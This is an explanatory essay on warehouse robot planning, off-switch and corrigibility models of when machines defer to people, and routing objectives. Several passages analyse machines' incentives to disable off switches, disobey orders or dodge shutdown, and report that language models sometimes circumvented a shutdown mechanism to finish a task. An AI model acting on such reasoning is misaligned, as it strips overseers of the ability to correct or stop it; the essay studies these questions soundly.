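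In a simulated warehouse, the method did not reduce conflicts when people walked both ways along the aisles, because no clear pattern emerged. It did reduce conflicts when every aisle was one-way for people. The forecast succeeded because this rule made people predictable, and workers in a real warehouse would have to follow it.

Petković and colleagues instead forecast the movements of individual workers. Their fleet manager gives each worker a route, for example on a handheld screen, and reserves the cells along it from the earliest moment she could arrive to the latest moment she could leave. If she walks at 1 to 1.6 metres per second, she reaches a cell 16 metres away after 10 to 16 seconds, and one 48 metres away after 30 to 48 seconds. The manager therefore has to close each cell to robots for longer the farther ahead it plans for her.

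The software treats a worker as off her route when she stays outside a narrow ellipse around its next stretch for four checks in a row. This rule allows for the side-to-side sway of walking. The software then estimates whether she is heading for her assigned destination or for one of the four corners of the warehouse, by comparing the progress she made towards each with the progress she could have made by moving elsewhere. Reserving every likely route could block a large part of the floor, so the planner reserves only the longest stretch those routes share. It stops all the robots and tries to plan around that stretch. If it succeeds, the worker receives a new route; otherwise, the system tells her to stop immediately.

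The researchers compared this with two alternatives. One had no forecast and replanned only when a worker came close enough to a robot to stop it. The other assumed that workers would keep walking at the same speed and turn as little as possible. They ran each version in ten 750-second simulations, in which workers left their routes at random places.

| | No forecast | Constant-speed forecast | Intention forecast |
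|---|---|---|---|
| One worker: deliveries | 67.3 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| One worker: close encounters per minute | 5.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Three workers: deliveries | 51.5 | 36.1 | 66.6 |
| Three workers: close encounters per minute | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With three workers, the intention forecast raised deliveries by 29%, while the cruder forecast cut them by 30%. A poor forecast can therefore be worse than none, because the planner clears space where nobody is going. With one worker, the intention forecast reduced close encounters by 91%, but the cruder forecast reduced them slightly more. Oddly, without a forecast, encounters were about forty times rarer with three workers than with one, and Petković and colleagues leave the effect of adding workers to future research. The gain in deliveries is more convincing than the gain in safety, and neither result comes from real workers.

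### Robots that wait for pickers

Li and colleagues study a warehouse where contact between people and robots is part of the job. Robots carry boxes, and human pickers fill them with items from the shelves. A robot that arrives at a shelf waits there until a picker has loaded it, which blocks the aisle if it is narrow. The planner has no data on where the pickers are, because most warehouses do not track them. Its only information about them is which robots are busy with a picker, and it removes those robots and the cells they occupy from the map until the robots are free.

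CARVS starts from a simple greedy rule that sends each robot to the nearest available task. It adds three changes:

- If a blocked aisle makes a robot's destination unreachable, the robot goes to a waiting point where it will not cut off part of the map.
- Two robots that are in each other's way on the way to a pickup can swap tasks.
- An empty robot gets a random first task, so that robots do not all crowd around the shelves nearest the packing stations.

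Li and colleagues tested it on two published maps and two layouts of real warehouses, with up to 100 robots and 50 workers. The tasks came from real warehouse records, each repeated ten times to make the problem harder. The workers were simulated. They walked along the shortest paths, and every pick took exactly ten seconds. The simulation also assumed that robots and people would never collide. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that the robots they observed reliably avoided people, and that workers could easily step through the gap between a robot and the shelves. The study is therefore informative about congestion but cannot show that the arrangement is safe.

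With 100 robots on the smaller real layout, CARVS ran out of planning time about 91% less often than the greedy rule. On the larger layout, the changes to destinations and tasks at least doubled the number of completed tasks, and random first tasks added at least another 10%. Several older planners completed almost no tasks on the real layouts, but that comparison is less informative because the researchers had to adapt them to a problem they were not designed for. One of these planners kept swapping robots' destinations, and fewer than 1% of the delivery paths it planned ended at the right packing station.

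Another of the older planners can reserve each cell for some time before and after a robot's planned arrival, so that a delay does not upset the plan. With 20 robots on the smaller real layout, it completed 3,703 tasks without this margin and 989 with a margin of ten seconds on either side. With more than 40 robots and the margin, it completed none. The margin reserved 21 time slots instead of one for every cell on a robot's path, and the planner took too long to find paths around these reservations.

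### Who pays for the margin

The margin can also burden workers in ways that counts of deliveries and conflicts don't measure. If a one-way rule adds 15 metres to each of a worker's 100 trips in a shift, she walks an extra 1.5 kilometres, which takes about 17 minutes at normal walking speed. She also has less choice about how to do her job.

Forecasting may also require surveillance. Petković and colleagues' system needs every worker's location. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses a camera system to track people and map where they spend their time, then proposes new safety fields. Tracking can make a margin safer and smaller, but the same records could show a manager which workers are slow or take long breaks. CARVS doesn't use tracking, but its planner gets less warning of which aisle will be blocked next.

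Pickers may also be pushed to work faster. In Li and colleagues' simulation, 80 robots on the larger layout completed 13,966 tasks in 10,000 seconds. With 50 workers, that is one task per worker every 36 seconds for nearly three hours, and the simulated pickers never slow down. Ten-second picks led to about twice as many timeouts as instantaneous ones, while pickers' walking speed made little difference. These results give managers a reason to press people to pick faster, and the fleet's figures would improve even if the pickers were exhausted.

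Choosing the number of workers involves a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues explain that robots stand idle when there are too few workers, and workers wait when there are too many. They aim to keep workers "fully engaged", which usually means having fewer people than robots. In their simulations, completed tasks rose almost in proportion to the workforce up to about 50 workers, and more slowly after that. If the goal is high output per worker, the firm should stop hiring around there. But workers rest during some of the waiting that this avoids, and the simulation leaves out the benefit of rest because its workers never tire.

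Real pickers might find the pace comfortable or have other tasks between picks. A simulation cannot show whether they do, but a trial in a working warehouse could if it recorded walking distance, pace, injuries and complaints alongside deliveries. Li and colleagues suggest letting some robots keep moving when the planner runs out of time, which would recover some of the lost output without asking anyone to pick faster.

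## When to defer to one person's order

A system can keep its distance from people without judging whether they are right, but an order may require it to weigh a person's judgment against its own. When a supervisor tells a warehouse controller to drop a plan that its own estimate favours, she may know something that is missing from the controller's data, or she may be making a mistake. Deferring means dropping the plan anyway. AI safety researchers have worked out when this gives better results than going ahead, mostly using small mathematical games between one machine and one person. The games leave out most of what happens in a warehouse or a power grid, but their conditions for deference are precise enough to check.

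### The off-switch game

The basic model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A machine has a proposed action and three options. It can carry out the action at once, which leaves the person no chance to stop it; switch itself off; or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to allow the action or switch the machine off. The action has a value U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The machine's task is to choose the option that is worth most to her. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each value U might take.

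Suppose a warehouse controller could take ten robots off restocking to clear a backlog of orders. Only the shift supervisor knows how badly she needs full shelves. The controller estimates a 90% chance that she gains 10 points from the change and a 10% chance that she loses 20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the controller asks first and she always answers correctly, she gains 10 points in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one, which averages 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking first is worth 2 points more than acting at once, even with a 90% chance that the change helps.

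Those 2 points are the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds for any set of probabilities. If the person always decides according to her own interests, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better whenever U could be either positive or negative.

The result depends on her answer carrying information about U. If lightning switched the machine off at random, waiting for the lightning would never beat the better of acting and switching off. The result also depends on the machine being uncertain about U. If the machine is certain that U is 7, it expects 7 from acting and 7 from asking a perfect supervisor, so it gains nothing by asking. If she might refuse by mistake, asking is worse. A machine with a fixed goal therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, and in the game, uncertainty about the goal can remove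 that reason.

### How often the person can be wrong

Now suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer with probability e. Refusing a good change lowers the expected value of waiting by 0.9 × 10 × e = 9e, and approving a bad one lowers it by 0.1 × 20 × e = 2e, so waiting is worth 9 − 11e. The table also includes a case where the controller is only 60% sure that the change is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait | Waiting is best if |
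|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 − 11e | e is below 2/11 (18%) |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is below 3/7 (43%) |

At 60%, the controller should consult even a supervisor who is wrong two times in five. On its own, it would leave the robots where they are. Her approval is unreliable, but it identifies enough of the cases where they should move to be useful.

People refuse good plans and approve bad ones at different rates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a general formula with a separate rate for each mistake. In the 90% case, waiting is worth 9 − 9r − 2a, where r is how often the supervisor refuses good plans and a is how often she approves bad ones. If she approves everything without looking, the result is 7, the same as if the controller had never asked. If she catches every bad plan but refuses a quarter of the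 good ones, the result is 6.75, slightly worse than not asking. An overcautious supervisor can therefore do more damage to the output than an inattentive one, who only adds delay.

The tolerable error rate can also be far lower than 18%. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a digital assistant that is about to book a hotel whose value to its user, Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right, so an error rate above about 1.2% makes booking without asking the better choice. Like the warehouse controller, the assistant is 90% sure that its action is right, but an unwanted booking leaves Alice only 5 points worse off on average, so her veto prevents little harm. Neth also includes the possibility that a noisy line turns "yes" into "no", a problem shared by any control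 room that relies on radio.

Neth also points out that the argument for waiting assumes that the machine maximises average results. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a machine that follows one may do better by its own standard if it doesn't ask, because in the worst case the answer will mislead it. Designers often want this kind of caution in vehicles and power grids, so they cannot assume that a cautious planner will also defer.

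### Confidence reduces deference

A fixed error rate is crude, because a supervisor is more likely to notice a disastrous plan than a slightly bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model the person as noisily rational, so that her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. When the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

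|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β is again the amount of randomness in her choices. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the 90% case has μ = 7 and σ = 9. The controller should then wait as long as β is no more than 5.8. At that level she would wrongly refuse an action worth 7 points about 23% of the time. Suppose the controller then collects more data on her preferences, and σ falls by half. The highest acceptable β drops to 1.4, and she may now refuse such an action by mistake only 0.8% of the time before the controller does better without her.

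A system can therefore become less deferential just by accumulating data, without anyone deciding that it should. This is harmless if what the system has learned is true, but a system that has learned something false will be confident and hard to correct.

Designers might respond by making the machine less certain than its data warrant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it strengthens the machine's reason to wait but makes the machine less useful to the person, especially when it has many actions to choose between. Deference is also plainly wrong in some cases. Their example is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

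Some of what looks like human error comes from the way the system asks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who must choose between two options she cannot compare, such as a plan that is faster and one that is easier on her staff. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that assumes she always has a definite preference will treat this as randomness and give her answers less weight. An operator's screen could avoid the problem by letting her reply that neither plan is clearly better.

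### Learning from orders

In a control room, the person often gives an order before the machine acts. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this case with a "supervision model". In every round the person orders an action, and the machine either carries it out or does something else. Each action has features, such as travel time, congestion and the number of aisles left clear for pickers. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. She knows the weights, but the machine has to infer them from her orders, which are noisily rational.

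Milli and colleagues measure obedience and the advantage of independent action. Obedience is the probability that the machine follows the order. The advantage is how much more valuable the machine's action is, on average, than the action the person ordered. A machine that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

They then prove that a machine with a correct model can have such a gain. Its best strategy is to average over the weights the person might have, according to how probable her past orders make them, and choose the action that scores highest (Theorem 1). In every round, this does at least as well on average as obeying. Even if a supervisor often picks the wrong aisle, a hundred of her orders still show what she is generally trying to achieve, and the machine can use that when she makes a mistake. If its estimate settles on her true weights,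 it eventually avoids all the losses her mistakes would cause, obeying only the orders that are in fact best (Theorem 2). A machine using this strategy obeys every order only if the person never errs (Theorem 3).

Theorem 4 concerns the person's first order. Milli and colleagues compare the averaging strategy with a simpler one, maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. After one order, these are weights under which that order was right, so the maximum-likelihood machine obeys it, given a generous limit on the size of the weights. The exception is an order that no weights could justify. For example, if three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features, no weights make the middle one the single best choice. The averaging machine may disobey even a justifiable first order, because its prior assumptions can outweigh the order.

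Maximum likelihood has another practical advantage. Designers rarely know how error-prone a particular supervisor is, so they may choose the wrong value of β. That error can change the actions of the averaging machine, but not those of the maximum-likelihood machine.

In the simulations, each round offered 10 actions with 10 features, and β was 2. Weights and features were random. By a rough calculation, this simulated person gives the best order only about half the time, which left a machine plenty of room to improve on her. The maximum-likelihood machine did so, and its advantage rose towards the maximum as its obedience fell. With a more error-prone person, the machine learned more slowly but had more to gain in the end. An experienced controller handling routine traffic presumably errs much less, so the advantage would be smaller.

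### Why Milli and colleagues still favour obedience

All these gains depend on the machine's list of features containing everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some features, the machine disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than a machine that simply followed orders. When they added irrelevant features, the machine obeyed more than it did with the correct list, but it still ended up with the full advantage.

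A longer list of features gives the machine more ways to explain an order. A machine that scored plans only by line loads would have treated the Dutch grid operators' orders for simple switching arrangements as noise and corrected them. With simplicity on the list, the same orders are evidence of what the operators want. Unlike a person's random slips, a machine's error caused by a missing feature recurs whenever that feature matters, and the person's objections do little to correct it.

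Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to make machines err towards obedience until their models improve. In the long run they still want machines that decide intelligently which orders to follow. Their reasoning seems right for infrastructure, where people care about many things, most of which nobody has written down. It is weaker where a mistaken order could do serious, immediate harm, because their model measures average value and so treats a rare disaster the same as many small losses.

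They also propose a test for missing features. The machine obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether any weights would have made each order the best choice. If it often finds none, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a machine using this test did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood machine when features were missing, and just as well when they were not. A warehouse could run the same test on its records of managers' changes before letting any software reject such changes.

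### A stop order that needs no interpretation

A more basic flaw can make a machine ignore the person entirely. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines programming errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 point, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. In 5% of cases, the machine has this error and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 points to the expected result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected result is negative however well she gives her orders.

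An off switch does not help if the machine uses the same faulty calculation to decide whether to obey it. Carey then hard-codes the response, so that the machine shuts down on command whatever it has calculated. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, and the average result rises to +0.9. This requires only one small piece of software to be correct, rather than the whole model of what the person wants.

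The protection fails if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which the switch has no effect. Carey tried compensating the machine for the value it would lose by shutting down, so that it would have no reason to avoid the switch. The result was fragile, because the machine stayed within reach of the switch if a detour lowered its score by 0.01 points but took the detour if it added 0.01.

Another approach is to rank obedience to a shutdown order above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues show how to do this with a scale on which no amount of task success can make up for ignoring the order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five separate objectives, with deference at the top and the task at the bottom, and proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation even when the machine has learned each objective slightly wrong. Putting the rule into words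 is not enough. In tests that Benavoli and colleagues describe, language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Warehouse robots already have sensors that stop them near people, similar to Carey's hard-coded switch. This suits orders to stop, which are simple and usually safe to follow, but it does not help with other orders, such as sending robots down a different aisle.

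### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person who shares its goals.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a script that works on one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the script has these values:

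| | Script for version 1.0 | Script for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which script the assistant has. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and approve on version 2.0, because the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The average result over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

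Now suppose the assistant runs the older script without asking and asks only about the newer one. The older script yields +3 or −1. Asking less often makes each question more informative, because she can infer from it that the assistant has the newer script. She therefore approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The result is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

The assistant can fix this by telling her which script it has. She can then approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the result is (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always a best strategy in which it leaves every decision to her. This supports sending a control room the reasons for a plan along with the request to approve it.

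Complete explanations are rarely possible, though, and partial ones can make the machine wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the machine one more possible message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the person more information can also reduce waiting. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks her, and the result is 1. If she knows the full number, the assistant's best strategy is to ask about only one of two scripts, and the result rises to 4/3, so she is better off even though the assistant defers to her less.

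These examples show what is possible, but Garber and colleagues do not say how often such situations arise in practice. They also assume that the person works out what the machine's silence or questions imply. They prove that more information can make the result worse for a person who doesn't.

### Learning when to ask

Supervisors cannot answer every question. If a controller gives each of 200 robots a new task every two minutes, it makes 100 decisions a minute. A supervisor who needs ten seconds per decision can judge only six in that time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which the system learns when to use limited human attention and does not try to infer the person's goals.

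In the warehouse example, a good rule would select the six decisions where asking gains the most. At 90% confidence and a 5% error rate, asking about the ten robots gains 1.45 points. At 60% confidence it gains 5.3, so that question should come first. The online retailer that could predict which of its employees' price changes would help had the kind of data such a rule needs. But when the system goes ahead without asking, nobody finds out what the person would have said. A rule trained only on answers to past questions may therefore keep missing cases where the system should ask, unless the system sometimes asks at random.

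### One person, shared goals and time to wait

To apply any of this to infrastructure, somebody has to decide who "the person" is. The models include only one person, who knows what an action is worth. When the warehouse supervisor approves moving ten robots, a picker may have to walk farther, but the model still counts the approval as correct because only the supervisor's points matter. Agrawal and colleagues leave settings with several people in charge to future research and expect them to be harder.

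Machines that would each wait for approval if alone may not wait when there are several of them. For example, if two systems both have σ and β equal to 1, each should wait as long as it expects its action to be worth no more than 0.5. Each expects 0.4. If the effects of the two actions add up, both systems wait. But suppose that doing both brings a bonus of 0.15, as when two fleets each clear half of a blocked aisle. If one fleet goes ahead, the other's action is now worth 0.55, and that fleet no longer has a reason to wait. Effects that only add up are probably rare where systems share aisles, roads or power lines.

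The problem is worse when the systems have different owners. An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose systems detect a threat to the undersea cables they share. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets 6 points, and if both act immediately, each gets 3. A country whose system waits while the other acts gets 2. So if either country expects the other to act, it should act too, even though both would be better off if both waited.

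The models also assume that the machine works for the person who gives the order. A utility's software that turns down a customer's air conditioning works for the utility. Even if the software is certain that she wants a cooler room, the off-switch game gives it no reason to defer to her. She can refuse only if a contract or a law gives her that right, or if the designers built it in.

The assumption that fails most often is that a person has enough time to decide. Wängberg and colleagues mention share trading in milliseconds, where people cannot process the data fast enough to decide well. Suppose that in the 90% case every second of delay loses 1 point. If the supervisor errs 5% of the time, the controller should wait at most 1.45 seconds for her answer. If hurrying raises her error rate to 15%, the limit falls to 0.35 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the question.

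Switching off can also do harm. In the game it is worth zero, which is about right for a warehouse robot that can stand still for a while. But an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a grid controller that stops supplying reserve power may cause the failure it was meant to prevent. If switching off loses 5 points in the 90% case, waiting is worth 8.5 − 15e, and the highest error rate at which waiting is the better choice falls from 18% to 10%.

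In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) add that real systems make many decisions in a row. They describe a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one harmful and one useful. The machine proposes the harmful one, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine can infer that this proposal was bad, but the useful action may still be available, so it does better by staying on and proposing that next. Giving the person a third reply, "not that, but carry on", solves the problem because "shut down" then has only one meaning. An operator's controls should therefore have separate commands for rejecting a plan and for stopping the system.

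Freedman and Gleave also distinguish a machine that asks before every action from one that acts on its own when it is fairly sure but always stops when told to. The first kind of household robot would ask permission to pick up each mug. The second kind is more useful, and it suits infrastructure where a person can interrupt an action before it does much harm. If ten robots leave the shelves, a supervisor can call them back a minute later, so the controller may not need to ask her first. But once a driverless taxi has pulled out in front of a cyclist, an order to stop may come too late.

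## Weighing one person's freedom against everyone's efficiency

The off-switch game includes only one person's gains and losses. But when a driver insists on her own route, she may delay everyone else on it. A system that coordinates many people needs an objective, which is the quantity it tries to minimise or maximise. That objective determines how much delay to others the system will allow for the sake of one person's freedom.

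### Two roads

Suppose 100 drivers travel to the same city every morning. The slow road always takes 60 minutes. The fast road takes 0.6 minutes for each driver on it, so 6 minutes with ten drivers and 60 with all 100. If everyone chooses freely, all 100 take the fast road, because it is never slower than the other. Each trip then takes 60 minutes, for a total of 6,000 driver-minutes.

With x drivers on the fast road, the total travel time is 0.6x² + 60(100 − x) minutes. This is lowest at x = 50, when the fast road takes 30 minutes and the total is 4,500. The 50 drivers on the slow road still take 60 minutes, so they get none of the saving. Any one of them could cut her trip to about 31 minutes by disobeying and taking the fast road.

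If k of these 50 refuse and take the fast road, the total rises by 0.6k².

| Refusals | Time on the fast road | Total driver-minutes | Share of the saving that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 4,500 | 100% |
| 10 | 36 minutes | 4,560 | 96% |
| 25 | 45 minutes | 4,875 | 75% |
| 50 | 60 minutes | 6,000 | 0% |

Ten drivers who refuse the slow road and take the fast one save 24 minutes each, or 240 in all, but the 50 drivers already on the fast road lose 6 minutes each, or 300 in all. The first refusal adds 0.6 minutes to combined travel time, the tenth adds 11.4 and the fiftieth adds 59.4. A planner therefore gains little by forcing the last few drivers to comply, but combined travel time rises a lot if refusing becomes common.

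### Four objectives

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes two objections to restricting people for their own good. One is that it does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that it violates a right of autonomy whatever the consequences. The same disagreement affects how designers write a planner's objective. The planner can weigh a lost choice against minutes saved if losing a choice is a harm like any other, but if choosing is a right, it limits which trades the planner may make.

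A fixed constraint treats a person's freedom as a right. The planner minimises total travel time, subject to a rule such as "nobody's route may take more than 15 minutes longer than the alternative". Since the slow road takes 60 minutes, the fast road must take at least 45, so 75 drivers use it and the total is 4,875 minutes. The rule goes wrong in situations its designers did not foresee. If an ambulance has to get through on the fast road in 12 minutes, only 20 cars can be on it, and drivers on the slow road will take 48 minutes longer than the ambulance, which the rule forbids.

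A planner can account for the loss of choice by minimising T + λn, where T is total travel time, n is the number of drivers it sends to the slow road against their wishes, and λ is the penalty for each, in minutes. With λ = 12 it diverts 40 drivers, with λ = 30 it diverts 25, and with λ = 60 or more it diverts nobody. But many tiny benefits can outweigh any fixed penalty. Even at λ = 60, the planner would override one driver if that saved 1,000 others four seconds each, a total of 67 minutes. The penalty is also the same for a driver who slightly prefers the fast road and one whose father is dying in hospital.

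A price leaves the choice with the driver. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give the standard formula for a toll that makes drivers take account of the delay they cause:

toll = f × t′(f)

Here f is the number of cars on the road and t′(f) is the time that one more car adds to each trip. With 50 cars on the fast road, the toll is 50 × 0.6 = 30 minutes, converted into money. Time and toll then add up to the equivalent of 60 minutes on either road, so drivers can settle into the best split without being ordered to. But those on the fast road save 30 minutes and pay 30 minutes' worth of money, so nobody is better off until the revenue is spent. If the 100 drivers share it equally, each driver's total falls to the equivalent of 45 minutes.

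That calculation assumes that everyone puts the same value on time. People with less money would usually end up on the slow road, even on days when they were in a hurry. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote of taxes meant to stop people drinking that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to those who cannot afford it. A congestion toll has a better justification, because it prevents delays to others, but it shuts out poor drivers in the same way. Giving every driver ten passes for a month of 20 working days would let them save the fast road for the mornings when they need it most.

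A fleet can also offer drivers a shorter trip instead of money. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) models people who decide every day whether to drive independently or join a fleet, based on the travel times the fleets offer and how credible the offers are. In the two-road example, a fleet of all 100 drivers could alternate its members between the roads and offer an average trip of 45 minutes. But a driver who left and took the fast road every day would need only 31 minutes, and each departure would make the offer worse for those who stayed.

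The last option is to rank safety first, autonomy second and efficiency third. The planner chooses the safest plan, using autonomy only to break ties on safety and efficiency only to break any remaining ties. If the two roads are equally safe, it lets everyone choose, and the total is 6,000 minutes. If the slow road is safer by one crash in a billion trips, it sends all 100 drivers there, which also takes 6,000 minutes and leaves nobody a choice. Designers can avoid both results by treating all very small risks as equal and all detours under 15 minutes as acceptable, but safety and autonomy then work like constraints, and the total is again 4,875 minutes.

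For everyday traffic, a cap on detours with a written exception for emergencies seems the easiest of these to defend. It keeps most of the saving, and drivers can check whether the system has followed the rule.

### Counting options instead of minutes

A planner can also try to measure what people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that requires no knowledge of what anyone currently wants. For every goal a person might have, the software estimates C, the probability that she would reach it, reduced for delay. Her power, in bits, is

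I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has 2 bits. Squaring C favours reliable options, so two goals with a 50% chance each count for less than one certain goal.

The planner then combines everyone's power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ sets how strongly it favours people with little power. Take ξ = 1 and two people who can each reach two goals. Each contributes ½ to the sum. If the first person loses one of her goals, her contribution rises to 1. The second person's contribution cannot fall below zero, so no increase in his options can make up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to have this property.

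The protection is much weaker in a crowd. With 100 people who can each reach two goals, the planner would halve one person's options if the other 99 gained just over 1% each. This is the same problem as the thousand four-second savings. The method also needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, and its designers leave testing to a companion paper.

Another question is whose options to count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that moves boxes around a grid to give one user more control over what happens next. A bystander shares the grid, but the assistant's objective ignores him. He had less control than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. Even with the same layouts, the rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective. The simulation doesn't measure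 how common the problem is on real roads, but a navigation app could cause it if keeping its subscribers' routes open filled residents' streets with traffic.

### When interference is justified

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because the person interfering believes it will do her good. Under this definition, it is paternalistic to refuse a driver the fast road because she would enjoy the scenery on the slow one, but not to send her to the slow road to save other people time.

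For choices that mainly affect the driver, "soft" paternalism offers a workable rule. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he does. A "hard" paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew. A navigation system can follow the soft rule by warning a driver that her route is slower, asking her to confirm it and then complying.

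Mill allows society to use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and the two-road case involves such harm. When all 100 drivers are on the fast road, each driver delays each of the other 99 by 0.6 minutes, or about 59 minutes in total. That is nearly as long as the driver's own trip, so there is a serious argument for restricting who uses the road. But every driver causes the same delay, so Mill's principle gives no reason to remove one rather than another. Taking turns would be a fair way to decide.

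Emergencies strengthen the case for interfering, because the harm is serious and there is no time to ask. Limiting the fast road to 20 cars so the ambulance can get through brings the total to 5,040 minutes, which is still less than under free choice. But whoever can declare an emergency gains power over everyone else. If the restriction stayed after the ambulance passed, it would waste 540 minutes every morning compared with the best split. An emergency override should therefore end automatically unless someone renews it.

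Free riding is another reason to enforce the plan. Ten refusers have a 36-minute trip only because 40 other drivers stay on the slow road, and if those 40 notice, they may refuse too. But ten refusals waste only 60 driver-minutes in total, and cameras, fines and appeals could easily be a greater burden. The operator can count refusals and act if the number grows.

Some refusers also have good reasons, such as knowing that the slow road is flooded or having a sick passenger. It is better to let the ten refusers take the fast road if their reasons are worth more than six minutes each on average, on top of the time they save. But people also misjudge. The packers at Alibaba sometimes knew more than the algorithm, but departing from its instructions slowed the work overall. Asking drivers for a reason would help to separate good reasons from misjudgments, though some drivers would lie.

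Consent is harder to establish on a road than in a warehouse, because subscribers to a routing service have agreed to something but other road users have not. Moral contractualists would ask what everyone would agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motives. If drivers take turns, they all average 45 minutes instead of 60, and it is hard to see why anyone would object. If the same 50 people always take the slow road, they have much less reason to agree. Even people who have actually consented should usually be able to change their minds. Mill thought that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money.

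A default route with an easy opt-out is a kind of nudge. According to the encyclopedia, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend nudges as a way to help people reach their own goals. A default that delays a driver by 30 minutes for other people's benefit needs a different defence, even if she can easily opt out, and she should be told about the delay.

Kantian philosophers object to overriding adults' decisions because doing so treats them as means rather than as people with their own ends. Mill makes a related point when he writes that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". Defenders of traffic control can reply that few people feel insulted by a red light, but a red light stops whoever arrives. If routing software diverted the same people every day because they complain least, they would have a much better case that others are using them.

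People may also lose the ability to choose well. Mill warned that those who only follow custom end up with their capacities "withered and starved". Drivers who never pick a route may not learn the roads, and will struggle when the system fails. That may be acceptable for most commuters, who can wait or ask for directions. Losing skill matters more for control-room operators who have to take over in a crisis, so the system should leave them enough decisions to stay in practice.

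### Fleets that choose routes

Fleets of automated cars could reach the best split without giving orders to any human driver, but whether they do depends on their owners' objective. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) describes five objectives using two weights, one for human drivers' travel time and one for the fleet's own. The table applies them to the two roads, assuming that 50 of the 100 cars belong to one fleet and the 50 human drivers all take the fast road.

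| Fleet's objective | Weights (human, fleet) | Fleet cars on the fast road | Human drivers' time | Fleet's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0, 1 | 25 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Social | 1, 1 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Altruistic | 1, 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Competitive | −1, 1 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Malicious | −1, 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

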